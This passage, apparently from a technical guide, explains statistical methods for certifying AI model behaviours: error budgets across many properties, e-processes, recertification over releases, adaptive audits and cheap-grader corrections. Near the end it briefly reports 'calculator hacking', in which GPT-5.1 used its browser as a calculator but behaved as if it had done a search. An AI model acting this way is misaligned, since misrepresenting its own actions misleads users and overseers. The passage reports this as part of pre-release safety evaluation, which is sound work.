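Another argument in the same paper is more useful for certification. If the answers so far contain $k$ bits of information, the analyst can have received at most $2^k$ sets of answers, and the union bound can cover the analyst's next step after each set. Suppose an auditor keeps a test set secret and tells the developer only whether each version passed. If the developer stops at the first pass, every earlier answer must have been "fail", so ten rounds can involve at most ten different versions. The auditor can use the same prompts in all ten rounds if a pass requires 528 clean trials.

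If the developer keeps submitting new versions after a pass, there are $2^{10}-1$, or 1,023, possible versions over ten rounds, and the required number of trials rises to 988. If the auditor also shows the developer the failed prompts, the developer can fix the model on exactly those prompts, so the auditor needs a new test set.

### Families too large to list

A developer may want to promise that the model works for every group of users above a certain size. Nobody can list all those groups, because age ranges alone define infinitely many.

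If no trial fails, the tester doesn't have to correct for the number of groups. A group that makes up at least 5% of users and has a failure rate above 1% pushes the overall failure rate above 0.05%. So 5,990 clean trials with randomly chosen users, which certify an overall rate of 0.05%, also certify a rate of 1% for every group of that size. Testing a single group that makes up 5% of users would take almost as many random trials, because only about one in 20 would come from that group.

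If some trials fail, the failures may be concentrated in one group, so the number of groups matters again. But two groups that contain exactly the same trials count as one. Among 10,000 trials with users of different ages, age ranges can pick out only about 50 million different sets of trials. The natural logarithm of 50 million is 17.7, compared with 4.6 for a list of 100 properties.

The *VC dimension* extends this idea to other families of groups. It is the largest number of trials, $d$, from which the family can pick out every possible subset. Age ranges have a VC dimension of 2, because no range can include the youngest and oldest of three users but leave out the one in between. From $n$ trials, a family with VC dimension $d$ can pick out at most $(en/d)^d$ different sets when $n$ is at least $d$, so

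$$\ln m \quad\text{becomes}\quad d\,\ln\frac{en}{d}.$$

With 10,000 trials and a VC dimension of 20, this is about 144. The exact theorems have additional constants, so the formula is better for seeing how the required sample size grows than for planning a test. Dwork and colleagues note that a sample large enough for the whole family also makes it safe to choose a group after seeing the data.

### Stopping when the results look good

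Checking the p-value repeatedly also increases the chance of error. A tester who checks after 299 trials and again after 473 has a 7.6% chance of certifying a model whose failure rate is exactly at the 1% tolerance. Two more checks, after 628 and 773 trials, raise that chance to 10.7%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that, with no limit on the number of trials, the tester is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

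The remedy is to replace the p-value with the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with 1 unit and, before each trial, bets that the model will pass, at odds that give no expected profit if the null hypothesis is true. The record of the gambler's wealth is called an *e-process*. When the null hypothesis covers many possibilities, *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes the e-process as the lowest wealth across a set of games, one against each possibility.

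*Ville's inequality* limits how often the gambler gets rich by luck. If the null hypothesis is true,

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\delta) \le \delta.$$

According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the mathematician Jean Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin. With a 5% error budget, the tester can check after every trial and certify the property as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

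For a tolerance of 1%, suppose the gambler bets that the true failure rate is 0.1%. Each pass multiplies the wealth by $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by $0.001/0.01$, or 0.1. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is $0.99 \times 1.00909 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1$, so the game is fair. If the true rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. One possible run looks like this:

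| Trials so far | Failures so far | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 0 | 6.1 |
| 201 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 587 | 1 | 20.1 (certified) |

With no failures, the wealth reaches 20 after 332 trials, compared with 299 in a fixed test. With one failure, it takes 587 trials instead of 473. In return, the tester can stop or continue at any time and doesn't have to start again after a disappointing result. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that a tester who sets a maximum number of trials in advance can use a threshold below $1/\delta$ and still stop early.

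The union bound also applies here. For 100 properties, the tester certifies each one when its wealth reaches $100/0.05$, or 2,000, which takes 840 clean trials instead of 757.

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes for leaderboards that people update and check repeatedly. The researchers ran ten language models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In nine of the runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all 20. Their method settled 41 of the 45 comparisons between models after two runs while limiting the chance of ever reporting a false lead. The results apply only to the questions in the benchmark.

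### Recertifying every release

Each new release of a model is a new chance for a false certificate. The developer usually doesn't know how many releases there will be, so dividing the error budget equally isn't possible. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, describe a solution that gives release $i$ the share

$$\delta_i = \delta \times \frac{6}{\pi^2 i^2}.$$

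Since $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6}$, the shares add up to $\delta$ even if releases never end. For one property with a tolerance of 1% and a total budget of 5%, the requirements are as follows.

| Release | Error limit | Clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 348 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 486 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 668 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 806 |
| 50 | 0.0012% | 1,127 |

A developer who runs only 500 trials per release can certify the first two but none after that. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) uses the term "alpha-death" for this problem, in which the limits become so small that almost no later test can succeed. It is less of a threat here than in fields with a fixed amount of data, because the required number of trials grows slowly and the developer can run more.

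Tian and Ramdas also describe a way to recycle the error budget. If a release passes, its error limit is added to the next release's share. As long as every release passes, the tenth needs only 305 clean trials instead of 806. If one fails, the saved-up budget is lost. In their simulations, recycling gained little when true discoveries were scattered at random, but more when they came together at the start, as they would for a developer whose releases are usually good.

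A developer doesn't always need to count every release. Few people still depend on the first release by the time the fiftieth comes out, so the developer could promise a 5% limit over any 15 consecutive releases. Each release would then get one fifteenth of the budget and need 568 clean trials, however many releases there are. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses a moving window of this kind.

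They also studied how performance can decline when each release is compared only with the one before. In a simulation with 200 rounds of updates to a medical classifier, each update slightly worsened one of two accuracy measures and improved the other by half as much. One policy approved an update if tests showed that it was better than the current version on one measure and at most five percentage points worse on the other. Under this policy, both measures fell from about 79% to about 72%. When an update had to pass against all previously approved versions, with a limit on total errors, both stayed near 78%. Certificates with a fixed tolerance avoid this drift because every release has to meet the same standard. But each certificate still covers only the situations in its own test, and according to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*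 (2020), error control across updates can fail if the data change over time.

### Audits that choose their own targets

Auditors looking for weaknesses often decide what to test next from what they have just seen. Zhou and colleagues designed a test for audits like this. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all inputs, 5% in their experiments, and on which the model's accuracy is below a threshold. Their method tests two opposed hypotheses:

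- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that, within a budget of $b$ trials, their strategy will settle on groups where the model fails.

A separate gambler bets against each hypothesis. If the wealth of the gambler betting against the model's hypothesis reaches 20, the auditor has found a failure mode. If the other gambler's wealth reaches 20, the model has passed the audit. Each test can use the full 5% limit because the two hypotheses can't both be true.

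A failure can be detected at any time, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably pass a model before trial $b$. Until then, an auditor who has found no failure may still be about to find one. In their main experiment, $b$ was 40 and the accuracy threshold was 85%. Even if the model answered everything correctly, the wealth would take 19 trials, starting with trial 40, to reach 20, so the earliest possible pass was at trial 58.

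That experiment used 448 difficult science questions and simulated whether a model answered them correctly. In the worst version, accuracy in chemistry was only 25% to 40%. An auditor given the location of the failures in advance could detect them after about 15 to 25 observations. An adaptive auditor, which used a neural network to predict where the model would fail, needed more observations but did better than auditors that followed a fixed plan. In a second experiment, the method audited a system that extracts information about patients' housing, substance use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without having them identified in advance.

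Because the failures are so common, such small samples are enough to show that a model is bad at chemistry. But 20 trials without a failure would only support an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate.

A pass also depends on how good the auditor is. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass implies the absence of failure modes only as the budget grows without limit, and only if the auditor's strategy is certain to home in on a failure mode whenever one exists. Nobody can confirm from 40 trials that a strategy meets this second condition. In the simulations, auditors with a fixed plan often passed models that had a failure mode. These passes were statistically correct because the auditors' strategies could not find it.

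## Setting priorities under a fixed testing budget

Suppose a developer has a list of 200 properties and can run about 100,000 trials. Holding every property to a tolerance of 0.1%, with the Bonferroni correction and a 5% error budget, would take 8,290 clean trials per property, or about 1.66 million in total. The developer can run only about 6% of that number, so it will have to accept a looser tolerance or a weaker guarantee for most of the properties.

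Choosing which ones takes five decisions, best made in this order and before testing starts:

1. Rank the properties by severity and exposure.
2. Set a tolerance for each.
3. Choose a type of guarantee for each tier.
4. Divide the error budget.
5. Divide the trials.

A tester who begins with the last decision, by assigning 500 trials to every property, unintentionally makes the other four as well. If no trial fails, the corrected upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.6% for every property, whether the property concerns tone or nerve agents.

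### Ranking and tolerances

Severity is the harm one failure causes. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) score it for an AI agent that handles airline bookings. A task scores 5 if it involves an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a booking and needs payment or confirmation, 3 if it makes any other change, and 1 if the agent only looks something up.

Multiplying exposure, or how often a situation comes up, by the tolerance gives the number of failures a certificate allows. If users ask an agent to make 500,000 payments a month, a certificate at 0.1% is compatible with 500 wrong payments a month. A developer who finds that unacceptable needs a tolerance of 0.01% and ten times as many trials. A tolerance of 5% might still be acceptable for a rule about tone, even one that applies to ten times as many responses, because each lapse does little harm.

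Drug regulators rank the outcomes of a trial in a similar way. The FDA guidance distinguishes primary endpoints, which decide whether a drug works, from secondary ones, which can support additional claims. Exploratory endpoints, a third group, need no correction because nobody draws firm conclusions from them. A developer can likewise monitor some behaviors without making claims about them.

### A plan for 200 properties

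Suppose the developer sorts the list into 10 critical properties, 40 important ones and 150 ordinary ones. Users may rely on any single certificate in the critical and important tiers, so the developer caps the family-wise error rate at 2% for the critical tier and 3% for the important tier. The chance of even one false certificate among these 50 properties is then at most 5%. For the ordinary tier, the developer uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate at 10%.

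| Tier | Properties | Tolerance | Error limit | Clean trials each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | 0.1% | 2% family-wise | 6,212 | 62,120 |
| Important | 40 | 1% | 3% family-wise | 716 | 28,640 |
| Ordinary | 150 | 5% | 10% false discovery rate | 60 | 9,000 |
| All | 200 | | | | 99,760 |

The ten critical properties take 62% of the trials. The ordinary tier has three quarters of the properties and takes 9%.

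These tests allow no failures, so a model needs failure rates far below the tolerances to pass most of them. If the true failure rate is a tenth of the tolerance on every property, the developer can expect about 5 of the 10 critical certificates, 20 of the 40 important ones and 111 of the 150 ordinary ones. At a hundredth of the tolerance, the expected total rises to about 192 out of 200. Allowing some failures would help the weaker model, but the budget can't cover many of the extra trials this requires. Allowing three failures on each critical property would take about 12,200 trials per property, so the critical tier alone would exceed the whole budget.

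The ordinary tier uses 60 trials per property because, with only 45, one failed property could block every other certificate in the tier. At a tolerance of 5%, 45 clean trials give a p-value of 0.0994, just below the 10% limit, so 45 would be enough if all 150 properties had clean records. But the Benjamini–Hochberg limit depends on how many properties pass. If 149 records are clean and one is not, the limit for the clean ones falls to $149 \times 0.10/150$, or 0.0993, and none of the 149 can be certified.

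| Trials each | Clean records needed before any property gets a certificate | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 150 | 6,750 |
| 50 | 116 | 7,500 |
| 60 | 70 | 9,000 |
| 75 | 33 | 11,250 |

A model that fails 0.5% of the time on every ordinary property would almost never get the required 150 clean records with 45 trials per property. With 50 trials, it would reach the required 116 only about 60% of the time and get no certificates otherwise. With 60, it is practically certain to exceed the required 70. Going from 45 to 60 trials per property adds 2,250 trials, about 2% of the whole budget, and without them the tier will probably produce no certificates.

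### Dividing the error budget

The 2% and 3% shares were a judgment. A developer who only wants to minimize the number of trials can calculate the best division. A clean test with tolerance $t_j$ and error limit $\delta_j$ takes about $\ln(1/\delta_j)/t_j$ trials, so the task is to minimize

$$\sum_j \frac{\ln(1/\delta_j)}{t_j} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j \delta_j = \delta.$$

Moving a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ of error budget to property $j$ saves about $\varepsilon/(t_j\delta_j)$ trials. If that saving were larger for one property than for another, the developer could reduce the total by moving more budget to the first. At the best division the savings are therefore equal, which makes $t_j\delta_j$ the same for every property:

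$$\delta_j = \delta \times \frac{1/t_j}{\sum_k 1/t_k}.$$

The strictest properties get the largest shares of the overall error limit, because raising a property's limit saves more trials when its test is long. In the plan, each critical property would get an error limit of 0.357% and need 5,632 trials, while each important one would get 0.0357% and need 790. The two tiers together would take 87,920 trials instead of 90,760, a saving of about 3%.

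That saving requires allowing each of the most serious certificates ten times the error limit of the others. A developer might well prefer a stricter limit for the most serious ones. Limiting the chance of any false critical certificate to 0.5%, and giving the important tier the other 4.5%, would take 103,020 trials for the two tiers, about 14% more than the plan.

Tolerances affect the number of trials far more than error shares do. Relaxing the tolerance of the ten critical properties from 0.1% to 0.2% would save 31,070 trials, about eleven times as many as the best division of the error budget would save. Moving one property from the critical tier to the important tier would save 5,496. Time is therefore better spent deciding which tier a property belongs in than adjusting error shares.

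Shares of the error budget can also reflect the chance of success. The FDA guidance suggests weighing both the importance of an endpoint and how likely the drug is to succeed on it. *Improving power in genome-wide association studies* derives the weights that maximize the average number of real effects found, and they are largest for effects of medium strength. Extra error budget does little for very strong effects, which pass even a strict test, or for very weak ones, which rarely pass a loose one. For certificates, this favors giving larger shares to properties whose outcome is in doubt. The developer can identify them in a pilot run, as long as the pilot trials don't count toward the certificates.

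The best way to divide the trials themselves is harder to find. *Optimal multiple testing and design in clinical trials* (2021) describes an exact approach that finds the best test for every possible split of a fixed sample, then keeps the best split. This may be practical for a few groups of patients, but 200 properties have far too many possible splits. Grouping the properties into tiers leaves only three numbers to choose.

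### Testing in a fixed order

The plan tests each property in the first two tiers separately. A developer who is willing to order them can use fewer trials. In *fixed-sequence testing*, the tester lists the properties in advance and tests each one at the full $\delta$, stopping at the first that doesn't pass. The properties that passed get certificates.

No correction is necessary. To issue any false certificate, the tester must get past the first property on the list that the model violates. This happens only if that property's test wrongly passes, which has probability at most $\delta$. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the family-wise error rate is exactly the probability of this one mistake, so the method can use all of the error budget, while Bonferroni usually leaves some unused.

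Each test is as short as in an all-or-nothing gate, but the developer can still publish a partial pass. If there are 100 properties with a tolerance of 1% and the model fails 0.1% of the time on each, then with 1,049 trials and up to five allowed failures per property, the tester can expect about 96 certificates from 104,900 trials. The Bonferroni correction needed 138,800 trials to certify about 95.

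The weakness of this method is that one early failure prevents the tester from certifying any later property. If the model violates the third property, the tester will probably certify only the first two, however good the other 97 are. Short tests can also end the sequence early for a good model. With 299 clean trials required per property, the tester would certify an average of only about three properties of the model above before the first unlucky failure. In an example from the FDA guidance, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001. The second result cannot be declared significant, although Bonferroni would have accepted it.

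The order therefore matters a great deal, and ranking properties by severity may be a poor way to choose it. Critical properties have the strictest tolerances, so they are among the hardest to certify. Cancer researchers face the same conflict. Survival matters most to patients, but some trials make it a secondary endpoint and first test whether the drug delays the cancer's growth, because that result comes sooner and is easier to detect.

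Angelopoulos and colleagues test different settings of one model, starting with the most promising. They also describe a version with several starting points, each with an equal share of the error budget. A developer could divide 100 properties into ten sequences of ten, each with an error limit of 0.5%. Each property would then need 528 clean trials, and a failure would end only its own sequence.

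When the same property has several possible tolerances, the tester can check them from loosest to strictest. A failure rate above 2% is also above 1%, so the tester can check 2% first, then 1.5%, then 1%, using the same trials and the same error limit each time. An important property with one failure in 716 trials can be certified at 1.5% but not at 1%. The FDA guidance allows a similar sequence for a drug with a single endpoint, where the first test shows that the drug is not much worse than an existing treatment and the second shows that it is better.

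*Gatekeeping* applies the idea to whole tiers. In the serial version, the tester opens the second tier only if every property in the first one passes. The tester can then use the full 5% for each critical property, as in any all-or-nothing gate, and the full 5% for the important tier as a whole. The critical properties need 2,995 clean trials each and the important ones 666, for a total of 56,590 instead of 90,760. The guarantee still holds, because if the model violates a critical property, the second tier opens by mistake at most 5% of the time. If the model violates none, a false certificate can only come from the second tier, which has its own 5% limit.

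But a model whose true failure rates are a tenth of the tolerated rates would pass all ten of those critical tests only 5% of the time. Allowing up to three failures per test raises that to about 92%, but takes about 7,750 trials per critical property. The two tiers would then need more trials than the original plan, but would give a good chance of earning all ten critical certificates instead of about five. Serial gatekeeping suits a developer who won't release the model unless every critical property passes, because any certificates lost after a failure would have been for an unreleased model.

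In parallel gatekeeping, the second tier can be tested as soon as one property in the first passes. If the critical tier starts with the whole 5%, each of its properties has an error limit of 0.5% and needs 5,296 clean trials. When a property passes, its 0.5% moves to the important tier. If seven pass, the important tier has 3.5% to share, and each property there needs 701 clean trials. If only one passes, each needs 895.

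### Passing error budget along a graph

*Graphical approaches for multiple comparison procedures* (Bretz, Posch and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that includes Holm's procedure, fixed sequences and gatekeeping as special cases. The tester draws a point for each property and gives it a starting share of the error budget. Arrows between the points show where a property's share goes when that property passes. Each arrow's weight is the fraction of the share that moves along it, and the weights leaving a point add up to at most one.

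Suppose an agent has three properties, each with a tolerance of 1%:

- A: it doesn't make payments without approval.
- B: it doesn't reveal one customer's details to another.
- C: it doesn't invent citations.

Properties A and B each start with 2%, and C starts with 1%. When a property passes, half of its share goes to each of the other two. The tester runs 400 trials for each property. A record with no failures has a p-value of 0.018, and a record with one failure has a p-value of 0.090.

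If all three records are clean, A passes at 2%, and its 2% is split equally between B and C, raising them to 3% and 2%. B passes at 3%, all of which goes to C, the only property left. C then passes at the full 5%.

Now suppose A has one failure. In a fixed sequence that starts with A, the tester would stop there and certify nothing. With the graph, the tester can go on to B, which passes at 2% and sends half its share to each of the others. C then has 2% and passes, which leaves A with the full 5%, but A's p-value of 0.090 is still above that.

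| Properties with one failure | Certified by the sequence A, B, C | Certified by the graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| A | None | B, C |
| B | A | A, C |
| C | A, B | A, B |
| A and B | None | None |

The last row shows the drawback of favoring A and B. If neither passes, C has only its original 1%, so it would need 459 clean trials.

After each pass, the tester removes the property from the graph and redraws the arrows. If property $i$ has passed, the share of each remaining property $j$ becomes $\delta_j + \delta_i g_{ij}$, where $g_{ij}$ is the weight of the arrow from $i$ to $j$. The weight of the arrow from $k$ to $j$ becomes

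$$\frac{g_{kj} + g_{ki}\,g_{ij}}{1 - g_{ki}\,g_{ik}}.$$

The numerator adds the weight of the route that ran from $k$ through $i$ to $j$. The denominator accounts for budget that would have gone from $k$ to $i$ and straight back. After A passes in the example, the weight from B to C becomes $(0.5+0.25)/(1-0.25)=1$, which is why all of B's budget goes to C.

When several properties could pass, the final list doesn't depend on which one the tester takes first. The general theory behind the method requires a test of every combination of hypotheses, which means more than a quadrillion tests for 50 properties. *graphMTP* (2026) explains that updating the graph gives the same answer in at most 50 steps.

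The savings in trials are modest. Holm's method would certify nothing in any row of the table, because its first limit is 1.67%. But with 408 trials per property instead of 400, it would certify every clean record, including C in the last row. A graph is more useful for enforcing priorities. For example, if C has a starting share of zero, a good record on citations can't lead to a certificate until at least one of the two more serious properties is certified.

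As with Holm's method, a developer who wants to publish upper bounds should instead use Bonferroni, here with unequal shares. Bretz and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals that go with graphs often contain little information.

### Moving trials to undecided properties

All these plans fix the number of trials for each property in advance, but some of those trials soon turn out to be unnecessary. A critical property that fails 1% of the time will first fail after about 100 trials on average. If the test allows no failures, the remaining 6,100 or so trials can't change the outcome. Testers can stop at the first failure without a statistical correction, because stopping there can't cause a property to be falsely certified.

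Using the spare trials to extend another property's test is riskier, since it gives that property a second chance to pass. An e-process allows this because the tester may stop or continue at any time. With an error limit of 0.2% and bets on a true failure rate of 0.01%, a critical property needs 6,902 trials without a failure instead of 6,212, but each failure requires only about 2,557 more passes. Suppose two of the ten critical properties fail 1% of the time and the tester gives up on each at its third failure. That frees about 13,200 trials, enough to make up for five failures on the other eight properties. A model that fails at a tenth of the tolerated rate would have five or six failures on those eight.

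The general problem of which property to test next is known as the *thresholding bandit*, after the gambler who has to choose among slot machines. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare it to an exam, in which every candidate above a mark passes, as opposed to a contest for the top places. The tester has $T$ trials and has to put every property on the correct side of its threshold. The difficulty depends on the gap $\Delta_j$ between each property's true rate and its threshold:

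$$H = \sum_j \frac{1}{\Delta_j^2}.$$

For large $T$, the best achievable probability of misplacing at least one property falls exponentially with $T/H$. Their algorithm, called APT, comes within a constant factor of this rate. It tries every property once, then always tests the one with the smallest value of

$$\sqrt{n_j}\,\hat\Delta_j,$$

where $n_j$ is the number of trials so far and $\hat\Delta_j$ is the measured gap. A property with few trials or a rate close to its threshold has a small value, so it comes next. The thresholds can differ between properties, which suits a list with tiers.

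In the long run, this makes the number of trials proportional to $1/\Delta_j^2$. At a tolerance of 1%, a property with a true rate of 0.8% would get about 20 times as many trials as one at 0.1%, and 400 times as many as one at 5%. The tester should cap the trials per property because one borderline case could otherwise use up most of the budget.

The formulas are better for deciding each property's share of the trials than for deciding how many trials are needed in total. Locatelli and colleagues' simplified upper and lower bounds on the number of trials needed for the same error probability differ by a factor of 512. Qin and You (2025) have since given algorithms for the problem that are optimal in the limit of many trials, in *Dual-Directed Algorithm Design for Efficient Pure Exploration*. APT treats a false certificate and a missed one as equally bad, and it accepts any property whose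 measured rate is on the right side of the threshold. A tester can use APT to choose the next trial, but still needs a valid test, such as an e-process, before issuing a certificate.

An all-or-nothing gate calls for a different allocation, because a single violation is enough to fail the model. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, study how to decide whether the lowest of several averages is below a threshold. If the averages are pass rates, this is the decision a tester has to make at the gate. When the model violates a property, the best strategy puts nearly all the trials on the property with the lowest pass rate. When it violates none, the tester has to spread the trials over all the properties.

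By their formula, approving a model that fails 0.1% of the time on each of 100 properties takes at least about 39,000 trials on average, if the tolerance is 1% and both kinds of wrong decision must stay below 5%. Rejecting a model that breaks one rule 5% of the time takes at least about 64. The tester doesn't know beforehand which kind of model it is. Kaufmann and colleagues solve this with "Murphy sampling". Before each trial, the method randomly draws a set of plausible pass rates that always includes a violation, then tests the property with the lowest rate in that set. They prove that the share of trials spent on each property converges to the best share, whether or not the model has a violation.

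Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tried adaptive testing on recorded results from the airline agent, with 70 scenarios and 824 trials. Their method multiplies each scenario's severity score by a random draw from the range of plausible failure rates, then runs the scenario with the highest product. A draw can be high because a scenario often fails or because it has had few trials, so the method keeps testing scenarios it has little data on. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight would have found. Testing every scenario equally found 25% and used about a third of its trials on scenarios that never failed in any recording.

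Failures were common in that data. Equal testing found about 22 in 50 trials, so the method had plenty of failures to learn from. If failures happened only once in 1,000 trials, it would have almost none to learn from at first. Its advantage also shrank as the budget grew, because equal testing found 81% of the failures with 700 of the 824 trials.

The developer may also want to change the list itself partway through, for example by dropping properties that have clearly failed. *Adaptive graph-based multiple testing procedures* (Klinglmueller, Posch and Koenig, 2014) extends the graphical method to clinical trials whose design changes after an interim look at the data. The family-wise guarantee holds even if the researchers didn't specify the change in detail beforehand.

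### When the ranking is wrong

The main objection to tiers is that severity is a matter of judgment, and the statistics can't correct a bad judgment. Suppose the developer puts a dangerous behavior in the ordinary tier, and the model shows it 1% of the time. The model has a 55% chance of getting through 60 trials without a failure. A certificate issued on that result would be correct, because 1% is below the 5% tolerance, so the plan's error rates would not include this case. In the critical tier, the same behavior would almost certainly have failed certification.

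Adaptive testing can make this worse, because the ranking also determines where the trials go. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a wrong or incomplete severity score could lead their method to undertest the scenarios that matter. They also say that a scenario with few trials and no failures should count as unexamined, not as safe.

The developer can publish the ranking by stating each property's tier and tolerance on its certificate. A hospital can then see that the developer treated dosage errors as ordinary, and object. A written scoring rule like the airline one is easier to challenge than a list of tiers with no reasons. The developer can also ask several people to rank the properties separately and give each property the highest tier that anyone chose. Moving a property from ordinary to important takes 656 extra trials, so the budget leaves room for some caution. Moving one to critical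 takes 6,152, so the budget allows very few of these moves.

A published ranking shows the people who train the model where the tests are weakest. Rotating the thorough tests makes this harder to exploit. With each release, the developer could give 15 of the 150 ordinary properties the full 716 trials, for 9,840 extra trials. After ten releases, every ordinary property would have had one thorough test. A fresh random draw for each release would be less predictable, but each property would have a 35% chance of not being picked in any of the ten. Working through the list in a secret shuffled order covers every property and reveals less than a public schedule would.

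Neither remedy covers a behavior that isn't on the list. To find unlisted failures, the tester can read a random sample of ordinary conversations. A sample of 2,995 has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a given failure that occurs in 0.1% of conversations, though the tester still has to recognize it as a failure.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a large check of this kind at OpenAI. They take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next response, and run an automated search for types of misbehavior they don't already track. Looking back at GPT-5.1, they found that the search would have caught a problem they call "calculator hacking" before release. The model used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had done a search.

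That is one success with a fairly common behavior. Even after calculator hacking became a tracked behavior, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

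## Getting more evidence from each test

The testing plans so far assume that every trial costs the same, but grading is often the most expensive part. A developer can generate 10,000 answers to medical questions overnight, while a doctor may need several minutes to check each one. A second language model can grade all 10,000 much faster than the doctor, but it makes some mistakes. Several methods combine the two kinds of grades so that the doctor checks fewer answers and the statistical guarantee doesn't depend on how accurate the second model is.

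### Correcting a cheap grader

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the cheap grades for a first estimate and the expert grades to correct it. Suppose $N$ responses have only a cheap grade $f$, and a random sample of $n$ others has both a cheap grade and an expert grade $y$, where 1 means failure and 0 means pass. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat q = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i).$$

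The first term is the failure rate according to the cheap grader. The second term is the cheap grader's average error on the responses that experts also graded. If the cheap grader is too lenient, the first term is too low on average, and the second term is positive on average by the same amount.

For example, suppose a judge model marks 2,770 of 10,000 responses as failures, or 27.7%. Experts grade another 500 and find 150 failures. The judge flags 135 of these, misses 15, and wrongly flags 4 good responses. It therefore undercounts failures by 11 in 500, or 2.2 percentage points. Adding this to 27.7% gives a corrected estimate of 29.9%.

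The variance of this estimate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(y-f)}{n}.$$

In the example, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 1.0 point, compared with 2.0 points for the 500 expert grades alone. Without the judge, experts would have to grade about 2,200 responses to reach the same standard error.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many expert grades cheap grades can save. When cheap grades are plentiful, the fraction saved is roughly the squared correlation between the two kinds of grade. In one of the paper's medical examples, a model's blood pressure predictions had a squared correlation of 0.26 with the real measurements, and the number of patients who needed measuring fell from 187 to 142.

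A poor cheap grader can make the estimate worse than one based on expert grades alone. To prevent this, *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the cheap grades by a factor $\lambda$, which is estimated from the data and is near zero when the cheap grades are uninformative. The paper describes the resulting intervals as always improving on those from expert grades alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this is true only for large samples, because estimating $\lambda$ adds error. With 100 expert grades and normally distributed data, the correlation between cheap and expert grades has to exceed about 0.1 before the method helps. They also found that using the same grades to choose $\lambda$ and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. Training the cheap grader on the responses used for the correction causes the same problem, according to *Demystifying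 Prediction Powered Inference* (2026).

### Choosing which responses to grade

The experts' time may be better spent on responses that the cheap grader is unsure about. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, call this *active inference*. Choosing difficult responses more often would bias the estimate, so each correction is divided by the chance of choosing that response. If a draw picks response $i$ from a pool of $N$ with probability $\pi_i$, its correction becomes

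$$\frac{y_i - f_i}{N\pi_i}.$$

The estimate averages these corrections over all the draws. With 500 draws and equal probabilities, one missed failure raises the estimated failure rate by 0.2 percentage points. If that response had only a tenth of the usual chance of being drawn because the judge was confident about it, it raises the estimate by 2 points. A confident but mistaken judge therefore makes the estimate very noisy. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) proposes a way to limit this noise. The method in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) uses the data to set how strongly to favor uncertain cases.

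Past results can replace a judge model. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, used the records of 4,400 language models on 21,600 benchmark questions in two suites. They fitted a statistical model to the older half of the language models and used it to predict each newer one's answers. Their method picks questions whose answers are hard to predict or would reveal most about the new model, and updates the predictions after each answer. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions chosen this way gave an interval as narrow as about 7,500 chosen at random. Across both suites, random sampling needed about four to five times as many questions as this method, and the best existing methods needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many.

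Those savings depend on a long history of past results. On a benchmark with no such results, where the researchers transferred predictions from another benchmark, the gain over random sampling was at most 1.32-fold. Past results are also of limited use if the new model is unusual.

*CELEUS* (2026) uses small language models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to predict the errors of much larger ones. It also chooses which answers to check, and the tester can stop as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough. Compared with a standard e-process and random sampling, it reduced the labels needed for an interval 5 percentage points wide from 6,889 to 3,156 on movie review sentiment, from 8,144 to 3,242 on exam questions, and from 15,336 to 5,840 on news topics. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, regroups the questions as results come in. In a simulation, its intervals missed the true value 16.1%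 of the time, above the intended maximum of 5%.

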